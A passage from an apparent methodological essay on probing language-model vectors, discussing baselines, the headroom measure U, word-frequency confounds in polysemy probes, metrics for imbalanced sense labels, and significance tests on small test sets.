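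| Dataset | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Spelling predicts location surprisingly well because names in one region tend to resemble each other, and some entries include explicit clues, such as "Iowa's Dallas County". Still, the probes recover 63–77% of the headroom for world and US places, so Llama-2's vectors make much more information about location accessible than the spelling does. The smaller model's probes have an R² of 0.79 for both historical figures and entertainment, but they recover 46% of the headroom for historical figures and 75% for entertainment.

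For New York City, however, the smaller model's 0.22 is below the floor of 0.33, and the larger model's 0.36 is within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Names in this dataset often contain a borough or a number that reveals the location. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, since the largest did best. Garg points out that larger models may just make better use of the clues in the names.

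The published scores therefore neither establish nor rule out that the vectors encode a map of New York. U is also based on subtraction and has the same weakness, so vectors that had lost some information about spelling but gained some about the city could also score 0.22. Garg defines a conditional version of U, in which the probe receives both the vectors and the simple inputs. Applying it to the New York names would help settle the question.

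### Why U is often too high

The share of the headroom that the probe fails to recover is

1 − U = (ceiling − probe) / (ceiling − floor)

If we underestimate the floor, the denominator is too large, so the calculated unrecovered share is too small and U is too high. For example, if the probe scores 0.60, the true floor is 0.40 and the true ceiling is 0.90, then U is 0.40. Estimating the floor at 0.20 would raise U to 0.57.

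Underestimating the ceiling also raises U, because the probe's lead over the floor is then compared with a smaller headroom. With the correct floor and an estimated ceiling of 0.70, U would be 0.67. Both errors are likely, since each reference point is the score of the best possible predictor, and trained predictors tend to fall short of it.

Garg could not estimate the ceiling for place names, because no training set of names contains the knowledge needed to locate new ones. With the ceiling set to 1, the highest possible value, the percentages are approximate. A lower true ceiling would raise a positive U, while a better model of spelling would raise the floor and lower U.

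Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study of emphasis in speech shows how much U can depend on the ceiling. With the word-majority baseline as the floor, the linear probe's U is about 0.26 if the ceiling is the 79.9% limit from readers' disagreement, and 0.69 if it is the 68.8% scored by the study's best text model, which was fine-tuned. The true ceiling is probably between the two, so the probe probably recovers between a quarter and two thirds of what can be predicted from the text beyond each word's usual label.

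U also becomes unstable when the headroom is small. Garg examined probes that predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's vectors for a conversation. The wording alone predicts these with 92–98% accuracy. The published gender probe beat its floor by about 2 points and the education probe fell about 1 point below its floor, yet U was 0.27 for gender and −0.24 for education. The raw scores are more informative when the headroom is this small.

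### When the baseline is log frequency or a tree

Suppose the label is a word's concreteness rating and the baseline is log frequency. Conditional probing compares the R² of two ridge regressions on new words, one fitted on log frequency alone and the other on log frequency plus the vector. The ridge penalty shrinks the weight of log frequency too, so if log frequency varies much less than the vector's main directions, it may have little effect on the second regression's predictions. The comparison is then closer to plain subtraction. The simplest remedy is to exempt log frequency from the penalty in both regressions.

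Conditioning on log frequency also removes only its linear effect. In the earlier example where only mid-frequency words had the label, the probe would keep its 33-point lead with log frequency as an extra input, even though the label depends only on frequency. Adding log frequency squared or a set of frequency bands would fix this case. Using a decision tree's prediction as the baseline input is a more general solution.

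The tree's predictions must come from words that it wasn't trained on. A boosted tree fits its training words too closely, so a probe trained on those predictions would learn to rely on them and ignore the vectors, hiding a real gain. One can avoid this in three steps:

1. Divide the training words into five parts, and predict the label for each part with a tree trained on the other four.
2. Train one linear probe on these predictions alone and another on the predictions plus the vectors.
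3. Retrain the tree on all the training words, use it to predict the labels of the test words, and compare the two probes there.

Paetzold's study of word difficulty shows why it matters which predictor uses the baseline's features. Adding BERT's vector to the ridge regression produced a conditional gain of 0.109, but boosted trees achieved most of that gain without the vector. Giving the trees' prediction to the ridge regression as an input would show how much of the vector's gain remains.

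For sense labels, the baseline is the word's most frequent sense, and the right comparison depends on how the probe is built. A single probe for many words should receive each word's most frequent sense as an extra input. If each word has its own probe, as in Johansson's Swedish study, that input would be the same for every token, and the constant term in the logistic regression already accounts for it. Johansson's lead of at least 22 points over any most-frequent-sense baseline is therefore already a gain conditional on the baseline.

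The floor in U should be the score of the best of several tuned models on the declared features, because a log-frequency regression alone may underestimate it. The ceiling depends on the label. For a dictionary's number of senses, it is 1 in principle, because the word determines the number. In Garí Soler and Apidianaki's English test, BERT had an accuracy of 0.79 and log frequency 0.77, so U would be about 0.09. In their version with four bands, the accuracies were 0.49 and 0.41, so U would be about 0.14. Both values of U are rough, and using a decision tree on log frequency as the floor might lower them.

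For human ratings, the ceiling on R² is below 1 because an average over a limited number of raters contains some random error. If single ratings of a word have a standard deviation of 1.2 and each average comes from 25 people, the error variance of each average is 1.2² / 25, or about 0.06. If the averages have a variance of 1 across words, no predictor can be expected to exceed an R² of about 0.94.

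No single set of features is the correct baseline, so Garg recommends reporting U for a series of baselines, each adding features to the last. In the Othello study, a neural probe for the colours recovered 72% of the headroom above a baseline that used the move number and the square's position, but 45% when the baseline also included which player had placed a disc on which square. For words, the series could start with log frequency, then add length and part of speech, and finally a static embedding. If U fell sharply when length was added, that would point to a confound that matching words on frequency cannot remove.

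Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, handle correlated features by reversing the probe. Their encoding probe is a ridge regression that reconstructs the model's vectors from a list of known features. They remove one group of features at a time and measure how much less of the vectors' variance the regression explains. For word meaning, the features could be log frequency, length and number of senses. If removing the number of senses made no difference, the vectors would contain no linear information about it beyond what frequency and length explain.

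An encoding probe puts the features on a common scale by measuring each one's share of the variance in the vectors. Ordinary probe scores aren't comparable in this way. In one speech model, for example, Shen and colleagues could identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but we can't tell from those figures which of the two shapes the vectors more. However, an encoding probe would barely register a property stored in a direction along which words differ little, even if an ordinary probe could read it almost perfectly.

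## How word frequency can produce a misleading difference

Common words tend to have more senses, and a language model's vectors encode how common a word is, so a probe can predict the number of senses from frequency alone. Frequency can also affect the score when it is unrelated to the label, because a probe may be more or less accurate on the vectors of common words than on those of rare ones.

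### From frequency to the number of senses

Linguists call the tendency of frequent words to have more meanings Zipf's meaning-frequency law. According to *The origins of Zipf's meaning-frequency law* (2018), studies have confirmed it in various languages. In its strong version, the number of meanings μ grows with roughly the square root of the frequency f:

μ ∝ f^δ, with δ ≈ 1/2

A word four times as common as another would then have about twice as many meanings. But Ehara (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth*, notes that the law holds for averages over groups of words with similar frequencies and predicts the number of meanings of a single word very poorly.

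A probe can still gain accuracy from the average difference between common and rare words. Suppose a dataset has 100 common words, 80 of which have several senses, and 100 rare words, 20 of which have several senses. Giving every word the same answer scores 50%. A probe that reads only frequency from the vectors predicts "several" for the common words and "one" for the rare words, and scores 80%.

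A good frequency-only baseline also scores 80% here, so the accuracy gap is zero, as it should be. The gap becomes misleading when the probe has better access to frequency than the baseline. This can happen if the baseline is too simple to use its counts fully, as with a single cut-off, or if the counts come from the wrong texts.

Suppose that log frequency in the model's training text predicts a rating with an R² of 0.40, and that the vectors encode this frequency perfectly but nothing else that helps predict the rating. The baseline uses counts from another collection, which correlate at 0.9 with the training counts and differ from them in ways unrelated to the rating. Its R² is then 0.40 × 0.9², or about 0.32. The probe leads by 0.08 without any information about meaning. Conditional probing doesn't remove this lead, because adding the baseline's counts to the vectors still gives 0.40.

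In practice, the rating may not follow either set of counts exactly, but two imperfect counts usually predict it better than one, so the vectors can add to the baseline just by supplying the second. Garí Soler and Apidianaki took their English counts from Google Ngrams, while BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia. This difference could explain some of BERT's small lead over log frequency.

### How frequency shapes the vectors

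Frequency affects a model's vectors from the input embeddings onwards. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, followed the embeddings of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B across 339 training checkpoints and checked whether words with similar frequency ranks had similar embeddings. This match grew steadily throughout training, whereas the match between embeddings and most measures of meaning and grammar levelled off about 15% of the way through.

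Word vectors start out random, and rare words keep more of that randomness through training. Among the 1,000 most frequent words, only the top 100 had lost all trace of their starting positions by the end of training. The most frequent words are also mostly grammatical words such as "the" and "of", and Papadimitriou and Prince say they cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of grammatical role.

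In contextual representations, more frequent words also tend to have vectors that vary more between sentences. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, took ten BERT vectors for each of 500 words and measured the radius of the smallest sphere that contained them. The radius had a correlation of 0.63 with log frequency, so a linear fit on log frequency accounts for about 40% of the variation in radius. Every word had ten vectors, so common words didn't get larger spheres just by having more vectors.

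Polysemy could explain this result, since a word with several senses should have more varied vectors. Country names are a useful check because most have only one sense. Zhou and colleagues expected African countries to have smaller radii than North American ones because English books and Wikipedia contain much more text about North America. The average radius for African countries was 85% of that for North American ones. Frequent names probably also appear in more varied contexts, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate frequency, but it suggests that vectors can spread out without additional senses.

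This casts doubt on one of Garí Soler and Apidianaki's findings. For each polysemous word, they also sampled ten sentences that all used the same sense. BERT's vectors for the word in these sentences were still less similar to one another than its vectors for words with only one sense. They concluded that BERT had learned during training that the word has other senses. But the polysemous words were much more frequent than the single-sense words, and that difference in frequency could produce the same extra spread.

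### Whether models represent rare words less well

If a probe's accuracy depends on word frequency, the mix of common and rare words in the test set can change its lead over the baseline, even if the label is equally common among frequent and rare words. Suppose a probe is right for 90% of common words and 70% of rare ones, while the baseline is right for 70% of both. On a test set with nine common words for every rare one, the gap is 18 points. With the proportions reversed, the gap is 2 points for the same model and probe.

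There is good evidence that frequency affects how easily a linear method can extract facts from a language model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* examines 25 factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, the researchers looked for a linear map from the vector for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the vector from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). To test the map, they used it to edit the subject's vector and counted how often the model then gave another subject's object. Across relations, this success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects occurred together in the training text. In OLMo-7B, the maps worked consistently once the pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average.

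The reverse inference also works to some extent. A random forest of 100 trees was trained to predict the object's frequency from measures of how well the linear maps worked and from the language model's confidence and accuracy. On relations left out of its training, its prediction was within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. A forest without the measures of linearity did barely better than guessing the average frequency. The inputs were quality scores for relations, not word vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe can read a word's frequency from its vector. Tikhomirova and Wulff's frequency probes are better evidence of that.

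A linear method can miss something that a model knows. For one of the relations, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear map's success rate was only 44%. Stars and their constellations occurred together about 21 times on average. A linear probe might similarly miss what a model knows about rare words.

Rare words caused most of the errors in Li and Subramani's study, but the probe's own training may be partly to blame. Superlatives such as "tallest", for example, made up only 0.5% of the English words. The linear probe's accuracy on them, averaged over the layers of BERT-Base, was 0.759, compared with 0.971 for singular nouns. But a small neural network trained on the same vectors reached 0.939 on superlatives. Most of the missing information was therefore in the vectors, and the linear probe had failed to extract it, perhaps because it had seen so few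 examples. (There were only 52 superlatives in the test data.)

Zhou and colleagues found the opposite effect of frequency when they gave every word the same amount of training data. They trained logistic regressions to identify which of 1,000 words a BERT vector belonged to, using one training example per word. The error rate was 40% for words that occurred more than 10 million times in BERT's training text and 3% for words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times. Common words' vectors are more spread out, so one example is probably a poor guide to the others.

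In Li and Subramani's data, the probe also had more examples of common lexemes, which may be why they were easier there. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast is a good reason to give each word the same number of examples before attributing errors on rare words to the language model.

### Sense frequency in "may" and "must"

When labels apply to individual tokens, the relevant frequency is how often a word has each of its senses. Başar and colleagues tested whether models' vectors are biased towards the usual sense of a modal verb. In written American English, that sense is epistemic (likelihood) for "may" and root (obligation) for "must". The table shows, for each sense, the percentage of isolated sentences that a nearest-centroid classifier labelled correctly.

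| Model | "May", epistemic (usual) | "May", root | "Must", root (usual) | "Must", epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 99 | 27 | 98 | 19 |
| GPT-2 | 99 | 26 | 99 | 8 |
| RoBERTa | 99 | 95 | 95 | 87 |

With vectors from Pythia and GPT-2, the classifier nearly always chose the usual sense. For "must", the test data can't explain this because they were mostly epistemic, and the classifier's design can't explain it either. The vectors themselves seem biased towards the sense that is most common in written English.

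RoBERTa's vectors show little of this bias, probably because they also reflect the words after the modal, which often settle the sense, as in "must be". Adding a preceding sentence that made the sense clear removed the bias for Pythia, as it had for GPT-2, and the classifier recognised at least 90% of the examples of each sense. In recordings of mothers talking to young children, adding up to five earlier utterances raised GPT-2's score on epistemic "must" from 26% to 75%.

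The evidence that sense frequency causes the bias is indirect. Başar and colleagues took the sense frequencies from published studies of other texts because no one has labelled the senses in the models' training data. Without context, GPT-2 did better on root "may" than on epistemic "may" in the children's data, contrary to the expected pattern, though there were only 16 examples of each. Four small models, trained on about 5 million words of either child-directed speech or Wikipedia, showed no consistent preference that matched their training text.

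The results suggest that frequency can hide a difference as well as create one. A probe on GPT-2's vectors could tie with the most-frequent-sense baseline on isolated sentences but easily beat it on the same word in context. The tie would then be due more to the sentences than to the model.

### Matching words on frequency

The most direct remedy is to sort the words into frequency ranges and keep equal numbers of each label within each range, so that frequency no longer predicts the label. In the 200-word example, only 20 common words have one sense and only 20 rare words have several. Matching therefore keeps 20 words with each label in each range, or 80 in total, and the accuracy of a probe that uses only frequency falls from 80% to 50%.

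Matching words on frequency also discards 60% of the data, and the losses are heaviest where frequency and the label are most closely linked. *Confounds in neuroimaging* describes the same problem in predicting people's strength from brain scans, where matching men and women on strength removes many of the strongest and weakest people. This reduces statistical power and narrows the range the model can learn from.

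Garí Soler and Apidianaki matched words by frequency to check whether BERT's self-similarity still reflects polysemy. They divided the English words into the same four groups by number of senses as in their classification task, and into four frequency ranges. From each sense group, they kept 40 words from the lowest range, 99 from the next, 62 from the third and 39 from the highest. That left 960 of the 2,183 words.

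With English BERT, self-similarity still fell from group to group as the number of senses rose. The differences between groups were smaller than before, but all of them remained statistically significant in most layers. Frequency therefore explains some of the original pattern but apparently not all of it.

The results were weaker for other models. ELMo and context2vec still separated words with one sense from words with several, but no longer reliably separated the groups with several senses from one another. In French and Spanish, the distinction between one sense and several remained in at least one layer, but most of the finer distinctions disappeared. Greek BERT no longer put the groups in the right order.

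A weak but real pattern in Greek BERT could easily have vanished after matching, so the result does not establish that the model had reflected only frequency. Before matching, the largest difference in self-similarity between words with one sense and words with several was only 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the Spanish model. Matching also cut the Greek groups with several senses from 300 words to 166. A program had assigned the Greek sense labels, and no one had checked their accuracy.

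The English result isn't conclusive either, because the frequency ranges were so wide that the groups may still have differed in frequency within each one. The highest range ran from 49 million to 682 million occurrences, a factor of 14. If the number of senses grows with the square root of frequency, the most common words in that range would have almost four times as many senses as the least common. Narrower ranges would reduce this problem but leave even fewer words to compare.

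Garí Soler and Apidianaki balanced frequency and grammatical category in separate analyses. For the matched words, they compared only average self-similarities and didn't retrain their classifiers, so it is unknown how much of BERT's accuracy on the polysemy tasks would remain after matching.

A more demanding test would train the probe only on rare words with several senses and common words with one, reversing the usual relationship between frequency and polysemy. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses this design to check whether probes for grammaticality are detecting how probable a sentence is instead. It trains one probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, then tests it on other sentences. In the polysemy version, a probe that relied on frequency would learn to label rare words as polysemous and would score only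 20% on new words with the proportions of the earlier example, while a probe that relied on polysemy would do about as well as before. The difficulty is finding enough suitable training words.

### Scores by frequency range

Another option is to keep all the words but report scores separately for each frequency range. Readers can then see whether a lead comes mainly from common or rare words, and work out what the lead would be with a different mix of words.

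Each frequency range needs its own baseline. In the example, always answering "several" for the common words and "one" for the rare ones scores 80% in each range, the same as the probe that reads only frequency. The 50% that a constant answer scores on the whole dataset is therefore too low a baseline for either range.

Splitting the test set by word frequency makes each score much less certain. Dividing Garí Soler and Apidianaki's 126 test words into four equal groups would leave about 32 in each, and an accuracy of 79% on 32 words would have a standard error of about 7 points. Comparing scores within frequency ranges also doesn't stop the probe from learning to use frequency, and wide ranges still contain some frequency differences it can use.

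### Removing frequency from the vectors

One can also try to subtract the effect of frequency from the vectors before training the probe. *Family lexicon*, a study that relates language models to brain activity, uses this approach to control for the length of names. For word vectors, the steps are:

1. On the training words, fit a linear regression that predicts each number in the vector from log frequency.
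2. For every training and test word, subtract the prediction from the vector.
3. Train and test the probe on what remains.

In symbols, the corrected vector is

r(w) = h(w) − a − b log f(w)

where a and b are the regression's coefficients, each a list as long as the vector. The regression must not use the test words, since they would then influence the data on which the probe trains.

After this step, no number in the training vectors correlates with log frequency, so a linear probe can't recover log frequency from them, but it can still recover other functions of frequency. In the earlier example where only mid-frequency words had the label, the vectors contained both the rescaled log frequency z and its square. The regression removes z but leaves z², which is all the probe needs to get every word right. Adding z² to the regression would solve that case, but researchers rarely know which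 functions of frequency the vectors contain.

The regression also does not change the spread of a word's vectors, because it subtracts the same vector from every occurrence of the word. For a measure of spread like the one Zhou and colleagues used, one would have to remove the effect of frequency from the measure itself.

After correcting for word frequency, it is good practice to test whether the correction worked. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares regression with two ways of balancing the data as corrections for confounds. After each correction, it checks whether the brain scans still predict the confounds and whether the confounds still predict drinking. The equivalent for words would be to train a new probe to predict frequency from the corrected vectors, or to train a frequency-only baseline on the matched words. The check should include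 decision trees or a small neural network, because a linear test would miss a nonlinear effect such as z².

### Giving frequency to both predictors

Conditional probing, with frequency as the shared input, leaves the vectors alone and keeps every word, which is a considerable advantage on short lists.

*Confounds in neuroimaging* advises against including confounds among a model's inputs, because the model can then use the information that researchers want to exclude. This is a good reason not to report the combined model's score alone. The result in conditional probing, however, is the difference between two scores, and frequency contributes to both.

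The method assumes that the baseline extracts everything that frequency can predict, but even a decision tree can't correct for counts taken from texts other than the model's training data. The best solution is to count words in that data, where it is public. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* reports that counting about 10,000 terms in OLMo's 2 trillion tokens took around a day on 900 processors. When the training data isn't public, combining counts from several text collections should at least reduce the error.

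### When meaning makes a word frequent

A word may be common partly because it has many meanings, but all of these corrections treat frequency as a nuisance. People use "bank" to talk about money and about rivers, and both uses add to its count. *The meaning-frequency law in Zipfian optimization models of communication* (2014) shows that, in a family of mathematical models of communication, a word's frequency depends linearly on its number of meanings.

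Suppose, as an extreme case, that every meaning accounts for 1,000 uses, so that a word with m meanings occurs 1,000m times. Frequency then determines the number of meanings exactly. Even if a language model encoded that number perfectly, its vectors would add nothing to a frequency baseline. Matching words by frequency to compare those with different numbers of meanings would also be impossible, because words with the same frequency would always have the same number of meanings.

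Even when words can be matched by frequency, matching introduces a new difference between them. If two words each occur a million times in the training data, and one has a single sense while the other has five, each of the five senses occurs only 200,000 times on average. The model may have learned those senses less well, which could make the polysemous word look less distinctive than it would in ordinary text.

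Frequency could also influence meaning, if people are more likely to extend familiar words to new uses. Or lexicographers may notice more senses in words for which they have more examples. Part of the label would then reflect frequency rather than meaning, and a correction for frequency would rightly remove it. Counts of words and senses can't show which explanation is right.

It is therefore best to report the probe's lead both with and without a correction for frequency. In Garí Soler and Apidianaki's four-band test, for example, BERT scored 24 points above a baseline that always gives the same answer, but only 8 points above one that uses log frequency. The other 16 points might come from frequency alone, or from information about polysemy that overlaps with frequency.

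## Uneven labels and small test sets

One sense usually accounts for most of a word's uses, because people write about some things far more often than others. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, collected Wikipedia sentences for 20 ambiguous nouns. In the training sentences for "pitcher", the word means a baseball player 6,403 times and a container 18 times. A baseline that always answers "baseball player" is right for 99.5% of the test sentences, so a perfect probe could beat it by only half a percentage point of accuracy. On a metric that gives both senses equal weight, a perfect probe would beat the baseline by 50 points.

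### 900 tokens of one sense and 100 of another

Suppose a test set has 900 tokens of a word in one sense and 100 in another. A baseline that always chooses the more frequent sense is 90% accurate. A probe that correctly labels 880 tokens of the frequent sense and 40 of the rare one is 92% accurate. Its accuracy is only 2 points higher, although it identifies 40% of the rare-sense tokens and the baseline identifies none.

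A label's recall is the share of its tokens that a predictor labels correctly, and balanced accuracy is the average recall over all labels. The baseline scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%, and the probe scores (97.8 + 40) / 2 = 68.9%.

F1 also takes false alarms into account. It combines recall, R, with precision, P, which is the share of the tokens given a label that really have it:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

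The probe gives the rare label to 60 tokens, 40 of them correctly. For that label, its precision is 67%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 0.50. For the common label, its F1 is 0.96. Macro-F1 is the plain average over labels, and weighted F1 weights each label by its share of the test data. The table gives all four metrics as percentages, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Metric | Baseline | Probe | Gap |
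|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0 | 92.0 | 2.0 |
| Weighted F1 | 85.3 | 91.1 | 5.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0 | 68.9 | 18.9 |
| Macro-F1 | 47.4 | 72.8 | 25.5 |

Each metric answers a different question:

- Accuracy: how often is the predictor right on text with this mix of senses?
- Balanced accuracy: how often would it be right if all senses were equally common?
- Macro-F1: how well does it identify the average sense, counting both misses and false alarms?
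- Weighted F1: how well does it identify the sense of a typical token? The common sense can still dominate the result, as *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025) warns.

Balanced accuracy is usually the best measure of whether vectors distinguish two senses, because it doesn't depend on how common each sense is in the test set. With 900 tokens of each sense and the same recalls, the probe's balanced accuracy would still be 69%, but its F1 for the second sense would rise from 0.50 to 0.56.

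Changing the metric can change which predictor scores higher. A probe that correctly labeled 810 of the common tokens and 80 of the rare ones would score 1 point below the baseline on accuracy but 35 points above it on balanced accuracy.

A majority baseline can score above 50% on balanced accuracy with two labels. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of languages' grammatical features, it scores 75.1%. A single constant answer would score exactly 50%, so this baseline presumably picks the majority label separately for each feature. A word-majority baseline can beat 50% in the same way when words share a set of labels.

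### When guessing beats the most frequent sense

Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, trained a logistic regression on BERT's vectors for each of 401 words from SemCor. The average weighted F1 was 0.757, compared with 0.480 for choosing a sense at random and 0.441 for always choosing the most frequent sense.

Guessing can't be expected to beat the most frequent sense on accuracy, so the metric must explain this result. If a share p of a word's tokens have the most frequent sense, always choosing it gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) for that sense and 0 for the others. The weighted F1 is then

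p × 2p/(1 + p) = 2p²/(1 + p)

When a word has two equally common senses, always guessing the same sense gets a weighted F1 of 0.33, while a coin toss gets 0.50. This baseline beats the coin toss only when the sense it guesses makes up more than about 65% of the examples.

Many of the 401 words must therefore have had senses of fairly similar frequency, which is not typical of text. Nair and colleagues had removed the 79.3% of dictionary words for which SemCor records only one sense, as well as senses with fewer than ten tokens.

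The baseline's accuracy was considerably higher than its weighted F1 of 0.441. A word scores 0.441 when p is 0.59, and because the formula curves upwards, the average p over all the words can't be higher than that. If the probe's accuracy was close to its F1, it probably beat the most frequent sense by around 17 points in accuracy, compared with 32 in weighted F1.

### Accuracy and recall on twenty nouns

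The same thing happens with Loureiro and colleagues' 20 nouns. Their simplest BERT system uses the centroid method, which gives each token the sense whose average vector is nearest. They compared it with a fastText classifier, which averages static word vectors over the sentence and so works much like a bag of words. The table shows percentages averaged over the nouns. Always choosing the same sense for a word with k senses gives an average recall of 1/k across those senses.

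| Predictor | Accuracy | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent sense | 66.5 | 41.0 |
| fastText classifier | 93.8 | 84.9 |
| BERT-base centroids | 94.0 | 94.5 |

BERT beats fastText by 0.2 points on accuracy and 9.6 points on average recall. For "yard", BERT has lower accuracy than a baseline that always chooses the most frequent sense (76.4% against 84.7%) but higher average recall (86.1% against 50%). The published scores imply that BERT got 44 of the 61 sentences about ordinary yards right and all 11 about the yard on a sailing ship.

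Loureiro and colleagues report that their second metric, which they call macro-F1, reverses the ranking of two uses of BERT-large. Fine-tuning has higher accuracy than centroids (97.5 against 95.8) but lower macro-F1 (95.1 against 96.4). However, the published macro scores for centroids and fastText are consistent with average recall, while those for fine-tuning are consistent with F1. For "arm", fine-tuning and centroids each made one error in 164 sentences, which gives a macro-F1 of 99.2 whichever sense the error affects. Fine-tuning's published score is 99.2, but the centroids' is 99.6. For "pound", the centroids' published 94.3 corresponds to a macro-F1 of 80.3, below fine-tuning's 83.9. At least part of the reversal therefore comes from comparing recall with F1.

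A recent probing study changed its conclusion after changing its metric, for a reason other than uneven labels. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) compared probes for a word's last letter with 16 language models' own answers. The probes' lead fell from 42 points in the smallest models to 1 in the largest, and its correlation of −0.81 with the logarithm of model size appeared to show a strong trend. But the probes for the largest models were 99 to 100% accurate, which left little room for a lead. On log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which don't compress differences near 100%, the correlation was −0.31 and no longer significant. Acharya and colleagues had set their criterion in advance, so they dropped the claim of a trend.

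### Balancing the training data

Researchers often make rare labels count for more in training. A common method gives each label c the weight

w_c = N / (K N_c)

where N is the number of training items, K the number of labels and N_c the number of items with label c. With 900 tokens of one sense and 100 of another, the weights are 0.56 and 5, so each rare token counts nine times as much.

This weighting roughly multiplies the odds that a classifier gives the rare sense by nine. A baseline with no useful input would go from giving the rare sense a probability of 10% to giving it 50%, so its predictions would become guesses. A probe that gave the rare sense a probability of 1% would move only to 8% and still predict the common sense. Class weights therefore tend to change a weak baseline much more than a good probe.

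*Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (Bei, Chun and colleagues, 2026) probed BERT's vectors for words in *Pride and Prejudice*, which were labelled as time, space, causality, character or "others". With class weights, the probe reached 94% accuracy, and the same classifier trained on random vectors reached 47%. But 70.1% of the words were "others", so always giving that answer would have beaten the random vectors by 23 points. The probe's lead over this better baseline is 24 points, about half the published gap. On macro-F1, the random vectors did better than the constant answer, with 0.20 against 0.16, and the probe scored 0.78.

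Deleting examples of the common senses has a similar effect to weighting. When Loureiro and colleagues balanced their training data this way, the fastText classifier lost 5.8 points of accuracy and gained 4.6 points of average recall. BERT-base centroids changed by less than a point on both, since a centroid is an average and doesn't depend much on how many sentences go into it. BERT's lead over fastText went from 0.2 points of accuracy and 9.6 points of average recall to roughly 5 points on each. The original leads had depended heavily on how each classifier handled sense frequency.

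Balanced training can also raise balanced accuracy while lowering macro-F1. For "pitcher", it raised fine-tuned BERT-large's recall on containers by 10.3 points and lowered its recall on baseball players by 0.4, so balanced accuracy rose by 5. But that 0.4-point drop means the model mislabelled about 11 more of the 2,806 baseball sentences as containers, and only 13 sentences were about containers. Precision for containers therefore fell by 46 points and macro-F1 by 12.7. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) uses balanced training data and macro-F1, so false alarms may lower its scores for rare labels in the same way.

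Balancing the labels can create a confound. Acharya and colleagues sampled words so that the answers to "how often does this letter occur?" would be more evenly spread. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so word length alone predicted the answer with 43.9% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for always guessing the most common answer. Probes beat the best predictor based only on the word's surface features for just 2 of the 16 models. After a redesign that removed clues from length, repeated letters and the choice of letter, probes beat that predictor for 14 models.

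### Two or three words out of 126

In the polysemy study, BERT scored 0.79 and log frequency 0.77 on the same 126 words. These rounded scores mean that BERT got 99 or 100 words right and frequency got 97.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items. Words that both predictors get right, or both get wrong, don't help decide which is better. Let b be the number of words that only BERT gets right and c the number that only frequency gets right. If the predictors are equally good, each of these b + c disagreements is like a coin toss. For b > c, the exact two-sided p-value is

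p = 2 Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b+c), summing over k from b to b + c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki report no such test for their classifiers, and the scores alone don't determine b and c. But b − c must be 2 or 3, and no split with that difference is close to significant. If BERT leads by three words, the p-value is smallest when frequency is never right where BERT is wrong, and it is then 2/2³ = 0.25. It is 0.38 for a split of 4 to 1 and 0.45 for 5 to 2, and it keeps rising with more disagreements. If BERT leads by two words, the smallest possible p-value is 0.50.

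Even in the most favourable case, BERT would have needed a lead of six words, or 4.8 points, for a p-value below 0.05. If the two classifiers disagreed on 20 words, BERT would have needed to be right on 15 of them and wrong on 5, a lead of 8 points.

The four-band test is less clear. BERT scores 0.49 and frequency 0.41, a difference of about 20 of the 252 words. That difference is significant if exactly one of the two classifiers was right on fewer than about 95 words. If their errors were unrelated, there would be about 125 such words. Their errors probably overlap to some extent, so BERT's lead may well be significant, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

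### Confidence intervals

The usual 95% interval for an accuracy p on n items is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it in simulations and found it too narrow for small test sets: with 100 items, it contained the true value 92.5% of the time. It also shrinks to nothing when every answer is right. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval,

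[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 71% to 86% when 100 of 126 words are correct, and 77% to 100% when all 13 container sentences are correct. In Bei and colleagues' test data, only eight words had the causality label. The probe found six of them, so the interval for its recall is 41% to 93%. When a metric gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, this uncertainty carries into the overall score. One more error on those eight words would lower the balanced accuracy over all 1,527 words by 2.5 points.

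The interval for a gap should use the differences between the two predictors on each item, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. Predictors tend to find the same items hard, and pairing the scores removes that shared variation. The standard error of an accuracy gap is approximately

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

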